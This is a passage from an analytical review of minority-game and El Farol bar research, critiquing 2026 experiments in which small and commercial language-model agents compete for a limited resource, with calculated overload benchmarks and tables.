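The camps become unequal because agents change disposition. When the fine exceeds the prize, even an agent that wins half its rounds loses (1 − R)/2 points per round on average. It reaches a threshold of d after about 2|d|/(1 − R) rounds, which for d = −4 is 80 rounds at R = 0.9 and 16 at R = 0.5. Agents in a losing camp tend to reach the threshold at about the same time. Many then join the other camp, which becomes too large and starts losing. *Temporal oscillations and phase transitions in the evolutionary minority game* (Nakar and Hod, 2003) reports that agents' chances of winning oscillate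 in this way, and that they swing more widely for extreme agents than for those in the middle.

Chen and colleagues put the boundary between camps and clustering at

|d| = A(1 − R)√N

where A is a constant of order one. Camps form when agents tolerate larger losses than this before changing. If A is 1 and R is 0.9, the boundary is about 3 points for 1,001 agents and 10 points for 10,001. So a population can form two camps when it is small and lose them when it grows, although no agent has changed its way of learning. In this account, the agents end up in the middle because they adapt too quickly, and no confusion is involved.

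Researchers also disputed whether the reversal was real. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, in *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, pointed out that Hod and Nakar had let agents draw a new p from anywhere between 0 and 1. The main simulation by Johnson and colleagues had used only small steps. With steps of at most 0.1, Burgos and colleagues found no regular oscillations, and they attributed the clustering mainly to the larger jumps.

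Hod and Nakar, in *Strategy updating rules and strategy distributions in dynamical multiagent systems*, replied that the distribution depends on both the step size and what happens at the ends of the range. If an agent that steps below 0 bounces back, small steps at R = 0.8 give an almost flat distribution. If it reappears near 1, as though the range were a circle, extreme agents do worst again. They found oscillations in every version, though these were weaker with small steps and bouncing.

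Chen and colleagues' mechanism explains most of this. Small steps keep agents from crossing to the other camp quickly, so the camps stay more equal and extreme agents do better. A circular range lets an agent go from always opposing the prediction to always following it in one small step. According to *Theory of the Three-Group Evolutionary Minority Game*, their theory fits simulations of the original game very well but deviates from simulations of the three-group game, for which it was developed.

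Neither side's results support the original claim that competing agents generally divide into extremes. When the fine is larger than the prize, a large population in these simulations has a flat or nearly flat distribution at best, and often clusters in the middle.

### When capacity is not half the population

Johnson, Leonard and colleagues, in *Evolutionary freezing in a competitive population*, set the game in a bar again, with an adjustable number of seats. The register now predicts whether the bar will be overcrowded, and an agent that follows it goes only if the prediction is no. The +1/−1 rule applies, so an agent loses a point for staying away when the bar isn't overcrowded. The agents never learn how many seats there are. The simulations had 1,001 agents with a threshold of −4, and an agent that changed its disposition could draw any new value.

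When there were seats for half the population, the two camps formed as usual. As Johnson and colleagues added seats, the camp that followed the prediction grew and the other shrank. Average attendance rose but always stayed below capacity, and the swings in attendance grew rapidly even though there was more room.

The growing imbalance between the camps explains the swings in attendance. If the average disposition is 0.6, about 600 agents attend when the register predicts a quiet night and about 400 when it predicts a crowd. In this range the register predicts a crowd about a quarter of the time, so attendance has a standard deviation of about 87, compared with 16 if each agent tossed a coin.

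Adaptation stopped when capacity reached about 75% of the population. Beyond that point, attendance was practically always below capacity, the register always predicted a quiet night, and every agent had a disposition above 1/2. An agent with p = 0.6, for example, gains a point on the 60% of nights it attends and loses a point on the other 40%. Its score rises by 0.2 points per night on average, so the score has no tendency to fall to the threshold and the agent never changes its disposition. Adding more seats had no effect on attendance. The agents now form a single camp, and they leave seats empty because they score well enough to keep their dispositions.

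Johnson and colleagues discuss abundance, but the game is symmetric, so the number attending when seats are few equals the number staying away when seats are many. Their result therefore implies that a bar with seats for less than about 25% of the population is overcrowded practically every night. The register always predicts a crowd, and the agents mostly stay at home, but too many still turn up. If the average disposition were 0.7, for example, 30% of the population would attend a bar with room for 20%. Most agents would score a point on most nights for staying away, so they would have no reason to change. The scores do not reflect this permanent overload, which occurs when the resource is scarcest.

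### Constant users and constant abstainers

*Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games* (Whitehead, 2008) gives staying at home a fixed payoff instead of treating it as a right or wrong choice. The payoff is lower than that of a good evening at the bar and higher than that of a crowded one. The agents make no predictions and learn only from the payoffs they receive.

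Whitehead describes the learning rule with an urn of coloured balls. Each week an agent draws a ball and goes to the bar if it is green or stays at home if it is red. It then returns the ball and adds more of the same colour in proportion to its payoff. Suppose an agent starts with ten of each colour, and the payoffs are 3 for a good evening, 2 for staying at home and 1 for a crowded evening. The chance that it goes next week rises to 13/23, or 57%, after a good evening, but only to 52% after a crowded one. After a week at home it falls to 45%.

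Small differences between agents grow over time. Once some agents go to the bar regularly, they nearly fill it, and an occasional visitor is likely to arrive on a night when its own presence makes the bar too crowded. The visitor gets little from going, so it goes less often. The regulars then have more good evenings and go even more often.

Whitehead proved that, with probability one, this process ends in a state where a fixed set of agents always goes, exactly filling the bar, and the rest always stay at home. For 100 agents and 60 places, there are more than 10²⁸ such states. The agents are identical, so chance determines which of them become regulars. The proof concerns the limit and doesn't establish how long the process takes. It could take very long, because each evening changes the odds less as the urns fill up.

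This is the efficient but unfair arrangement that Farago and colleagues described. It avoids both overloads and empty places, which neither the two camps nor random requests can do. However, the two camps share their wins more equally.

Users and abstainers also don't oppose each other in the way the two camps do, because they don't respond to any signal, whereas the camps respond to the same signal in opposite ways. The arrangement lasts because staying at home has a fixed payoff. In the evolutionary game, by contrast, an agent that stayed away from a bar with room to spare would lose a point every time and soon change its disposition.

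### What people do

People in experiments have not sorted themselves as neatly as Whitehead's agents. Duffy and Hopkins reviewed earlier experiments in which people repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that becomes less profitable as more people enter. The average number of entrants was roughly what equilibrium theory predicts, but some people apparently switched between entering and staying out while others always made the same choice. Random choice, two opposing camps and fixed roles can all produce an average near capacity, so such an average is poor evidence of any particular split.

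Leady, in *Essays on Bounded Rationality and Strategic Behavior in Experimental and Computational Economics* (2011), had people play the El Farol game repeatedly in experiments that also involved simulated agents. Between rounds, players could see some of their opponents' earlier strategies and payoffs. They routinely copied the strategies that had done best and did not settle into fixed roles. This copying made the group as a whole worse off. Whitehead's agents can't copy anyone because they know only their own payoffs. Seeing what works for others may prevent players from sorting into roles, but Leady's result alone can't establish this because people differ from Whitehead's agents in many other ways.

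In *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour in Experimental Congestion Games*, Chmura and Pitz (2007) had students in Bonn play the minority game. Six groups of nine chose between two roads for 100 rounds, and those on the less crowded road earned a point. The standard deviation of the number on one road ranged from 0.67 to 1.50 across the groups. Choosing by coin toss would give 1.5, so no group did worse than chance on this measure and at least one did much better.

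The groups also differed greatly in how often their members changed roads. On average, fewer than one player per round switched in one group, and more than five did in another. If nine players chose by coin toss, an average of 4.5 would switch each round. The lowest figure suggests that at least one group came close to a fixed split, in which the same four people would win every round.

Chmura and Pitz distinguish two ways of responding to the last result. A direct player stays on the same road after winning and changes roads after losing, and a contrarian player does the reverse. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) found the same two responses in a related game with two unequal roads. In the minority game, a direct player who won stays on the winning road and one who lost moves to it, so all direct players choose the road that just won and all contrarians choose the road that just lost.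 If people followed these rules consistently, they would form a crowd and an anticrowd, much like agents with dispositions of 1 and 0.

That is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing opposition between people, but most players were not that consistent. Chmura and Pitz measured how strongly each person's changes depended on the previous payoff, and in some groups the average was close to zero, though individuals varied widely. The evolutionary game predicts that players move towards the extremes because the middle does badly, and the experiment doesn't show that either.

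Chmura and Pitz mainly tested a learning model similar to Whitehead's. Their simulated players could learn to choose road A, road B, the direct response or the contrarian one. All began with the same tendencies and came to differ over time. A model with only the two roads could not reproduce the data, but three sets of starting values for the full model gave averages within the range of the six groups on all six measures. This is evidence that people respond to their last result. It is weaker evidence for the model as a whole, because the starting values came from a search through a very large number of combinations and the averages only had to fall within wide ranges.

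Johnson, Manrique and colleagues (2019) argue in *Emergent dynamics of extremes in a population driven by common information sources* that extreme groups emerge in a society even when everyone has the same information and resources, and that social media algorithms designed to reduce division will probably strengthen these groups. Their model reproduces four sets of findings, including people's behaviour over time in controlled experiments, responses to "soft" and "hard" news in a Facebook study, and the growth of extremes in US House of Representatives votes.

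Of these, the controlled experiments are the most relevant to shared resources, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. The others show only that the model can produce a similar pattern. In the evolutionary minority game, agents become extreme because the minority wins, whereas in a House vote the majority wins. Legislators also answer to parties, donors and voters, any of which could push them apart. To show that the model's mechanism operates in the House, a study would have to find that representatives in the middle do worse because their own votes tip the balance against them. A match between two distributions can't show that.

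## Factions with members, and whether they fit within capacity

In the evolutionary minority game, an agent is in one of the two camps only while its disposition stays near 0 or 1, and it has no information about which other agents are in it. Johnson's 2026 experiment keeps the adjustable dispositions and adds small language models and factions. The models make the forecasts, and a program records each faction's members.

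Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents do harm when C/N is below about one half and help when it is above. He attributes this turning point to whether the opposing factions fit within capacity, but seven people tossing coins would have a turning point in the same place.

### Seven agents and six small models

Seven agents share a resource that can serve C of them in each round. Johnson tested every capacity from 1 to 6, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each. The agents use six language models from three families (OpenAI's GPT-2, which dates from 2019, EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's OPT), so at least two agents share a model. The models have 124 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They are small enough for phones, cars and other devices, which Johnson expects to compete for things like charging slots and bandwidth, but they are far weaker than the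 models people now use as agents.

The language model doesn't choose whether to request the resource. It supplies a forecast, q, which is the probability that demand will stay within capacity. The agent's disposition, p, is the probability that it acts on the forecast and not against it. An agent acting on the forecast requests access with probability q, and one acting against it does so with probability 1 − q. Overall,

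Probability of requesting = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the model forecasts a quiet round with probability 0.8, an agent with a disposition of 0.9 requests access with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and an agent with a disposition of 0.1 does so with probability 0.26. An agent with a disposition of 0.5 requests access half the time, whatever its model forecasts. If the forecast probability is 0.5, every agent requests access half the time, because following the forecast and opposing it lead to a request equally often.

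Scores follow the +1/−1 rule. The language-model agents know neither the capacity nor the size of the population.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication. At the lowest, all agents toss identical coins and request access with probability C/N. At the second, their coins have different biases. The next three levels add, in order, diverse language models, learning, and the ability to sense other agents, which leads to factions. Learning adjusts only one number per agent, its disposition. "Sophistication" here means having more of these components, and no level uses larger or more capable language models than another.

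At the top level, the program tracks each agent's faction and loyalty, and an agent whose loyalty drops too low defects to another faction. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents typically settle into two factions of three and one agent on its own.

The paper states that this extra layer of program produces the factions. The language models only forecast demand, and none of them proposed an alliance or chose a side. The experiment can therefore show how large factions become under these particular rules and how they affect demand, but not that language models would form factions on their own. Even the sizes may depend little on the models, since an odd number of agents can't divide into two equal factions unless at least one agent is left out. Running the same loyalty rules with random numbers in place of the forecasts would show whether the models contribute anything to the split.

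When the resource was scarce, model diversity and learning increased overload, while factions reduced it somewhat, by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of two. When the resource was abundant, diversity and learning reduced overload to nearly zero, and factions raised it slightly. These effects reversed near a capacity-to-population ratio (C/N) of 0.5. Johnson also checked populations of 11 and 15.

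Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 11.9 points. Each setting has 10,000 rounds, and if these were independent, the difference would be about 20 times its standard error. But dispositions and loyalties carry over between rounds in the same run, so the rounds are not independent, and the variation among the 20 runs is a better guide than the number of rounds. It is harder to tell what the difference means.

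### A turning point without factions

The simplest agents have built-in information that the agents with language models lack. An agent at the lowest level tosses a coin and requests access with probability C/N, which reflects exactly how scarce the resource is. Some of the apparent disadvantage of sophistication may therefore come from not knowing the capacity.

A fairer comparison is with agents that decide by tossing a fair coin in every round. The table gives overload rates for seven of these agents, for seven that match capacity, and for seven whose coins have evenly spaced biases (0, 1/6, 2/6, ..., 1). These rates were calculated from probability theory, not measured in Johnson's experiment.

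| Overload rate with seven agents | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 | C = 5 | C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each requests with probability C/N | 26.4% | 32.1% | 34.7% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 93.8% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Coins with evenly spaced biases | 98.5% | 85.0% | 50.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 0% |

Agents that decide by fair coins overload a scarce resource much more often than agents that use capacity-matching coins, and overload an abundant resource much less often. The order reverses between capacities of three and four, which lie on either side of C/N = 0.5. This happens even though the agents have no models, don't learn and don't form factions.

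The same is true of a population of any size. The chance of an overload rises with the probability of requesting, so fair coins overload the resource more often than requests made with probability C/N exactly when capacity is less than half the population. A turning point near one half among 11 or 15 agents is no evidence for factions, because fair coins would produce it too. If agents flip fair coins, scarcity should also do more damage in larger populations. With a capacity of 3 for 11 agents, fair coins overload the resource in 88.7% of rounds, and with a capacity of 4 for 15 agents they do so in 94.1%, although C/N is 0.27 in both cases.

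For independent agents with a fixed habit, the turning point is where C/N equals their own rate of requesting access, which need not be one half. Agents that requested access 30% of the time, for example, would overload the resource more often than the benchmark when C/N was below 0.3 and less often when it was above. Predicting whether agents will do better or worse than the benchmark before installing them therefore requires knowing both C/N and how often they tend to request access.

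In the last row of the table, one agent never requests access, another always does, and the rest lie in between. Average demand is still 3.5, but it varies less than with seven fair coins because the agents at the extremes are perfectly predictable. Demand therefore exceeds a capacity of two more often and a capacity of five less often. Johnson found that model diversity had effects in the same two directions. Any steady differences between agents could have produced those effects, whether or not the agents reasoned differently about the game.

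The supplementary information to Johnson's paper partly makes this comparison. It derives exact results for both coin-tossing levels, with worked examples for seven agents at capacities of two, three and four. If the unequal coins at the second level average one half at every capacity, they are already a population without language models, learning or factions, and should show much the same turning point.

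### Why the agents behave like coins

The rule that turns forecasts into requests explains why agents with language models might request access about half the time. If all agents receive the same forecast, the average probability of requesting depends only on their average disposition. When that average is 1/2, the rule gives

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

for every value of q. Agents with high dispositions request more often when the forecast is good, those with low dispositions request less often, and the changes cancel. Average demand is half the population whether the resource can serve one agent or six. The same holds if the models make different forecasts, provided the forecasts are unrelated to the dispositions.

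Johnson and colleagues had reached the equivalent result in their earlier bar game, which has no language models and no factions. If h is the share of rounds in which the register predicts a crowd, and p is now the average disposition, mean attendance is approximately

N × (h + p − 2hp)

Replacing h with 1 − q turns this into N times the rule above. Attendance is N/2 if the average disposition is 1/2. It is also N/2 if the register predicts a crowd half the time, whatever the dispositions.

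Learning can move the average disposition away from 1/2. In the bar game, this brought average attendance closer to capacity but never all the way. Such a population therefore overuses a scarce resource (capacity below 1/2) and underuses an abundant one (capacity above 1/2). The main regularity in the 2026 experiment thus follows from a model more than 25 years old, and Johnson's supplementary information maps the new experiment onto that model.

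Agents in the bar game stopped adapting when there were seats for more than about 75% of the population or fewer than about 25%. This suggests that seven agents would also stop adapting at a capacity of one (14%) or six (86%). The comparison is only rough, because the thresholds depend on how far an agent can move its disposition in one step, and because the simulations had 1,001 agents, whereas in a group of seven a single agent's decision can change the result.

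The predictions in the bar game came from a record of real results. Johnson and colleagues point out that random predictions from an outside source would not produce the abrupt changes, so the quality of the forecasts matters for the 2026 experiment as well. If a small model's forecasts hover around 0.5, the agent's disposition has almost no effect, its choices are effectively coin flips, and it has nothing to learn from. A plot of q against actual demand would show how far this happens.

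With a capacity of one, Johnson reports that the sophisticated agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. That is about as often as agents that flip fair coins (93.8%) and far more often than agents that match capacity (26.4%).

Missing information probably doesn't fully explain why language models in general overload the resource more often than the benchmark. The agents of Mori and Johnson, which ran on large commercial models, were told both N and C and still did so. Perfectly rational players would also exceed the benchmark under the +1/−1 rule. With seven agents and a capacity of two, suppose that everybody requests access with the same probability and nobody can gain by changing it. That probability is about 0.34, compared with a C/N of 0.29, and it produces an overload in about 45% of rounds, compared with the benchmark's 32%. This difference comes from the payoff rule alone,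 regardless of the agents' ability.

Johnson's practical warning still holds. An engineer who installs seven devices and two charging points knows both numbers, so she can program each device to request power with probability 2/7. If she wants to avoid overloads, that will work better than these language-model agents. But the comparison shows the value of building in the capacity ratio. Showing that intelligence itself does harm would require giving the ratio to all five levels or to none.

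### What factions do to the swings in demand

According to Johnson, factions help under scarcity because they reduce the variance of demand. If all seven agents moved as one herd, the variance would be proportional to 7² = 49. If they split into blocs of three, three and one that moved independently, it would be proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, which is 61% lower.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares factions with a single herd. Seven agents that all decide separately have a sum of only 7, so joining them into factions nearly triples the variance. The relevant comparison depends on how the agents behaved before they had factions. At the level below, they had different models and different dispositions, so there is little reason to think they moved as a herd.

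Lower variance can also lead to more overloads when average demand is above capacity, because demand then falls to a safe level less often. The next table shows this for four ways seven agents could arrange their requests. Each agent always requests access half the time, so average demand is 3.5 in every case. As before, these are calculations, not experimental results.

| Arrangement | Variance of demand | Overload rate, C = 2 | Average excess demand, C = 2 | Overload rate, C = 5 |
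|---|---|---|---|---|
| One herd of seven | 12.25 | 50% | 2.5 | 50% |
| Independent blocs of 3, 3 and 1 | 4.75 | 75% | 1.9 | 25% |
| Seven separate coins | 1.75 | 77.3% | 1.6 | 6.3% |
| Two strictly opposed threes, plus one | 0.25 | 100% | 1.5 | 0% |

We can check the second row by counting combinations. Each of the three blocs either requests access or doesn't, which gives eight equally likely combinations. In two of them, both three-agent blocs are idle and demand is zero or one. In the other six, at least three agents request access, which exceeds the capacity of two.

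With a capacity of two, the overload rate rises as the variance in demand falls. The herd overloads the resource least often, while the two strictly opposed factions, which have almost no variance, overload it in every round. With a capacity of five, the order reverses, and the opposed factions never overload the resource. Low variance keeps demand close to its average, so overloads become less frequent when average demand is below capacity and more frequent when it is above.

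Lower variance explains the size of overloads better than their frequency. With a capacity of two, the average number of requests above capacity, counting rounds without an overload as zero, falls from 2.5 for the herd to 1.5 for the opposed factions. The herd overloads the resource in only half of all rounds, and when it does, seven agents compete for two places. But Johnson's figure of 11.9 points is for the overload rate, so lower variance can't explain it unless average demand was at or below capacity.

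Factions may have reduced overload at a capacity of two by making demand more variable. Replacing seven agents that each flip a coin with independent blocs lowers the overload rate by only 2.3 points, from 77.3% to 75%. But if learning had first divided the agents into balanced camps, as it does in the evolutionary minority game, the initial overload rate would have been higher. The fall would be 10 points from the evenly spaced biases in the earlier table, and 25 points from two strictly opposed groups of three. The observed fall of 11.9 points lies within that range. Under abundance, more variable demand should increase overload, and Johnson found that factions did increase it slightly.

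The other possibility is that members of factions requested access less often. Among independent agents at a capacity of two, lowering the average demand from 3.5 to about 3.05 would cut overload by 11.9 points. This doesn't explain why factions made things slightly worse under abundance, unless they affected average demand differently there. The overload rate alone can't distinguish a lower average from wider swings, but the full distribution of demand at each level could. Johnson's supplementary information has an appendix on how splitting into factions suppresses variance, but it compares factions with a herd, which doesn't answer the question for a resource that is overloaded on average.

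### Whether the factions have to fit

Johnson says the turning point comes where opposing factions first fit within capacity. This is right for two strictly opposed groups of three and one independent agent. Demand is three or four in every round, depending on the independent agent, so the resource is always overloaded at a capacity of two, half the time at three, and never at four.

To prevent overloads, the factions must be opposed as well as small enough to fit within capacity. If two factions of three act independently, both request access at the same time in 25% of rounds. They then need six places, which exceeds a capacity of five even though either faction would fit alone. Without factions, overloads would occur in 6.3% of rounds.

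Two opposed factions that include nearly everybody must each contain about half the population, so they begin to fit within capacity at about C/N = 0.5. Average demand also equals capacity at that ratio if agents request access half the time. Both explanations predict the same turning point for any number of agents, including 7, 11 and 15, so finding it there can't favour either.

If the loyalty rules produced smaller factions, such as three pairs and one agent on its own, each faction would fit within a capacity of two, so Johnson's account would seem to put the turning point there. But that capacity would be safe only if the factions took turns. If they acted independently, and each requested access half the time, they would overload it in 69% of rounds, more than twice the benchmark of 32.1%.

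Johnson's own results also count against factions as the cause of the turning point, at least if "factions" means groups with recorded members. Diversity and learning make overload worse under scarcity and better under abundance. Factions then make it better under scarcity and worse under abundance, so they reduce the difference they are supposed to explain. The account is more plausible if "factions" means the camps that form when dispositions move towards 0 and 1. Those camps are opposed by construction and need no loyalty or defection. But the turning point is then a result about the crowd and anticrowd of the earlier models, and calling both kinds of group "tribes" obscures the difference between them.

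### Winning by staying away

Johnson reports a win rate of 84.2% and an overload rate of 91.5% at a capacity of one. Agents seem to do very well even though the resource rarely works, and Johnson notes that some individuals benefit greatly.

The 84.2% can't be an average over all seven agents. An overload at this capacity takes at least two requests, so at most five of the seven agents can win in an overloaded round. In any other round, at most one agent requests access, and only that agent can win. Even if every overload had only two requests, the average win rate could not exceed about 67%. If both figures come from the same runs, the higher one must be for particular agents that did much better than the rest.

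Those agents gained their points mainly by not using the resource. Requesting access wins only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so an agent that wins 84.2% of the time must win at least 75.7% of all rounds by staying away, which is about nine in ten of its wins. An agent that never requested access would win 91.5% of the time but never receive the resource.

The profit also depends on other agents continuing to overload the resource. If an overload shut the resource down for that round, all seven agents together could have used it in at most 8.5% of rounds, compared with 39.7% if each had requested access with probability 1/7.

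The payoff rule also helps sustain the overload, as it did when seats were scarce in the bar game. If an agent confidently forecasts an overload, a disposition of 0.6 is enough for it to gain more points than it loses, even though it still requests access in 40% of rounds. A few such agents are enough to overload a resource that can serve only one.

### What an overload costs

Even the basic finding, that sophistication harms under scarcity and helps under abundance, depends on measuring success by the overload rate. That measure is reasonable if exceeding capacity brings down the whole resource, as it might on a power grid, but many overloads are milder. For example, if five cars arrive at two charging points, two charge and three wait.

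The table compares the calculated average number of agents that the resource serves per round with fair coins and with capacity matching, under both assumptions.

| Average number of agents served | C = 2, overload serves nobody | C = 2, only the excess goes unserved | C = 5, overload serves nobody | C = 5, only the excess goes unserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each requests with probability C/N | 0.90 | 1.54 | 2.74 | 4.54 |
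| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.38 | 1.93 | 3.12 | 3.43 |

If nobody is served during an overload, the table matches Johnson's results, and agents that request access half the time do worse than the benchmark when the resource is scarce and better when it is abundant. If only the excess requests go unserved, these agents do better when the resource is scarce, because their frequent requests keep it busy, and worse when it is abundant, because too few of them request it and part of it sits idle. In the electric-car example, with two charging points for seven cars, the population with the higher overload rate would charge more cars.

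When capacity is abundant, overloads are rare, but places go unused. With a capacity of five, agents that flip fair coins leave an average of 1.6 places unused, compared with 0.5 for agents that match capacity. Current language models can have a similar problem. Ezaki and colleagues report that groups of AI agents underused resources even when they shared evidence that capacity had increased.

Johnson has better support for the claim that the effect of an added ability depends on how plentiful the resource is. Evidence for this predates the use of language models. *Dynamical interplay between local connectivity and global competition in a networked population* describes a version of the El Farol game in which some agents are linked and exchange information. The outcome in that model depends on both the level of resources and the density of the links. With modest resources, a few links widened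 the gap between successful and unsuccessful agents, while many links made the population fairer.

How agents learn can matter even more than the ratio C/N. When staying at home has a fixed payoff, Whitehead's agents eventually neither overload the bar nor leave space unused, whether it has room for two in seven of them or five in seven. C/N determines only how many of these agents become regular users.

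## Behavioural types among large commercial models

Johnson's small models only made forecasts, which a program turned into requests. In an experiment that Mori and Johnson released two weeks earlier, in February 2026, large commercial language models decided for themselves whether to request the resource, knowing the population size and the capacity. Most groups of these models still overloaded the resource more often than capacity-matching randomisation would. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can do worse because they form tribes. Their evidence is weak, because the comparison of larger and smaller models is poorly controlled and the "tribes" are categories into which the researchers sorted agents afterwards. The experiment's clearest result is that a sentence or two in the prompt can change demand considerably.

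### Three or four agents with personalities

The experiment consisted of 43 runs with 154 agents in all. Each run lasted 30 to 100 rounds and had three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. The smaller models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Newer models have since replaced all six. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23 as the shutdown date for both GPT models. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has redirected requests for the two Gemini models to newer ones since December 1. Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment exactly through the companies' standard services.

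The prompt gave each agent the number of players, the capacity and the goal of maximising its total payoff under the +1/−1 rule. Every round, the agent received the attendance figures for the last five to ten rounds and the results of its own choices. It replied with a choice, a confidence level and a brief reason. Agents could not communicate, and they were not told that the other players were language models.

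Each agent also had one of six personalities. The neutral one added nothing to the prompt. The prompts for the other five described a risk-averse agent who preferred to avoid crowds and stay home when in doubt, a contrarian who liked to do the opposite of what most people would do, a trend-follower who believed that patterns repeat, an optimist who expected the bar not to be too crowded, and a pessimist who assumed everyone else would come.

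In some runs, a program also reversed each final choice with a probability of 15%, to keep the agents unpredictable. An agent that always chose to request access would then request it in about 85% of rounds, and one that never chose to would request it in about 15%.

### One personality at a time

Mori and Johnson tested four of the personalities in groups of three agents. The agents in each group all had the same personality and shared a resource with a capacity of one. All these groups used the larger models. The last column of the table gives the calculated request rate that would produce each overload rate if the agents chose independently.

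| Group of three, capacity of one | Overload rate | Implied request rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-matching randomisation | 25.9% | 33% |
| Fair coins | 50% | 50% |
| All risk-averse | 25% | 33% |
| All contrarian | 70% | 64% |
| All trend-followers | 81% | 72% |
| All optimists | 89% | 79% |

The risk-averse agents did about as well as the benchmark, since a gap of 0.9 points is well within chance variation over 100 rounds. The other three groups did worse than even agents that flipped fair coins would. Coin flipping is a more reasonable standard for agents told to maximise payoff, because the +1/−1 rule in this setting rewards requesting half the time.

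Mori and Johnson's own measure of diversity gives little support to their suggestion that the overloads come from synchronised choices. The measure is the square of the number of agents divided by the sum of the squared correlations between them, so for three agents it runs from 1, if they always act alike, to 3, if their choices are uncorrelated. The four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and the fair coins scored 2.80. Random reversals would not have hidden strong synchronisation, since three agents that always made the same choice, and requested access half the time, would still have scored about 2 after the reversals.

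Mori and Johnson caution that the measure only detects whether agents depart from their own averages at the same time. Optimists that all request access in nearly every round can therefore score close to 3 while behaving almost identically. Their overloads then come from high average demand, so more randomness around the same average would not fix them.

Herding does not easily explain the trend-followers' behaviour. An agent that expects recent attendance to continue should stay away after a crowded round. If all three did this based only on the last round, they would alternate between crowding the bar and leaving it empty, and overload it half the time. The actual overload rate was 81%, so at least 62% of rounds must have been overloads that immediately followed another overload. The prompt may have contributed to these repeated overloads, since its only example was that low attendance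 would probably stay low, which is a reason to go.

### Larger and smaller models

The comparison of model sizes used four agents and a capacity of two. The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for capacity-matching randomisation. Johnson later cited this result as evidence that poor coordination is not limited to small models, but did not mention the uncontrolled differences between the runs.

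Synchronisation alone can't explain the larger models' overload rate of 72.5%. An overload takes at least three requests, so this rate implies an average demand of at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2 requests per round, which is above capacity. The larger models therefore requested access too often on average. The smaller models' overload rate requires an average demand of only 1.6, so synchronisation could in principle explain all of it. If all agents chose independently, the overload rates would correspond to request rates of 74% for the larger models and 64% for the smaller ones.

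Those rates differ by ten points, while the implied rates for the four personalities range from 33% to 79%. A somewhat different mix of personalities could therefore explain the gap between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson describe the prompts as matched across model sizes, but they warn that the mix of personalities and the method of adding randomness may have differed, because the 43 runs varied several things at once.

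The method of adding randomness could matter a great deal. Suppose four independent agents request access 74% of the time and overload the resource in 72.5% of rounds. If a program then reversed 15% of their choices, the overload rate would fall to about 60%. This would close two-thirds of the gap with the smaller models without any change in the models themselves.

Mori and Johnson report the two percentages without standard errors, confidence intervals or a significance test. They say future work should add these and use identical settings for both sizes. The comparison also involves more than size, since the dates in Anthropic's model names show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about a year and a half newer than Claude 3 Haiku. "Capability" here means the choice of a more advanced commercial model, which can differ from the other in training as well as size.

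The newer models that Ezaki and colleagues tested could randomise when given separate identifiers, so these results also do not show that capable models cannot randomise.

### Sorting the agents into three types

To look for behavioural patterns, Mori and Johnson pooled all 154 agents and described each by five measures: how often it requested access, its longest spell without access, how unevenly its requests came, how efficiently it obtained the resource, and how often it requested access during an overload. A clustering algorithm then divided the agents into three groups so that each agent was as close as possible to its group's average.

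The table shows the averages for each type. An agent that requests access either gets it or runs into an overload, so subtracting the fourth column from the second gives the share of rounds with access. The bottom row is a calculation for four agents that match a capacity of two over 100 rounds.

| Type | Rounds with a request | Rounds with access | Rounds with a request during an overload | Longest spell without access |
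|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opportunistic" (48.1% of agents) | 84.5% | 10.8% | 73.7% | 35.0 rounds |
| "Aggressive" (27.3%) | 58.6% | 38.0% | 20.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| "Conservative" (24.7%) | 20.0% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 73.5 rounds |
| Capacity matching | 50% | 25% | 25% | about 13 rounds |

The names are misleading. The "Opportunistic" agents request access most often, and three of them requested it in every round without ever getting it. The "Aggressive" agents request access less often but get it most often.

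The request rate of the "Opportunistic" agents is almost exactly the 85% expected of an agent that always chooses to request and has 15% of its choices reversed. The "Conservative" rate is not far above the 15% minimum expected of an agent that never chooses to request. Many of these agents may have made the same choice in nearly every round, and much of the variation may have come from the program's reversals. Some runs had no reversals, so this can't be true of all the agents.

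The clusters are moderately distinct. The average score was 0.458 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares how close an agent is to its own group with how close it is to the next nearest group. A second clustering method gave similar groups. But the measures depend partly on the length of the run. An agent in a 30-round run can't go 70 rounds without access, so the "Conservative" type may contain too many agents from long runs, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge.

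They regard the absence of a "Steady" type, whose members would behave like the capacity-matching benchmark, as the central finding of this analysis. However, the algorithm returned three types because they had set the number to three. A capacity-matching agent would also look much like an "Aggressive" one, as the bottom row of the table shows. The resemblance is closer with three agents and a capacity of two, where such an agent would request access in 67% of rounds and get it in 37%. Some steady agents may therefore have been classified as "Aggressive".

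Mori and Johnson describe the "Conservative" agents as a silent failure, because a device that goes 100 rounds without power is effectively broken. But holding back can do well on the score that the agents were instructed to maximise. If the resource were overloaded in 80% of rounds, an agent with the average "Conservative" behaviour would win 63% of rounds, mostly by staying away, while one with the average "Opportunistic" behaviour would win only 17%.

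### Whether the types are tribes

This experiment has no equivalent of the loyalty and defection that mark a "tribe" in Johnson's March paper. Agents of the same type came from many different runs. Even agents in the same run saw only total attendance and did not know each other's identities or strategies, so they had little basis for favouring an ally or punishing an opponent.

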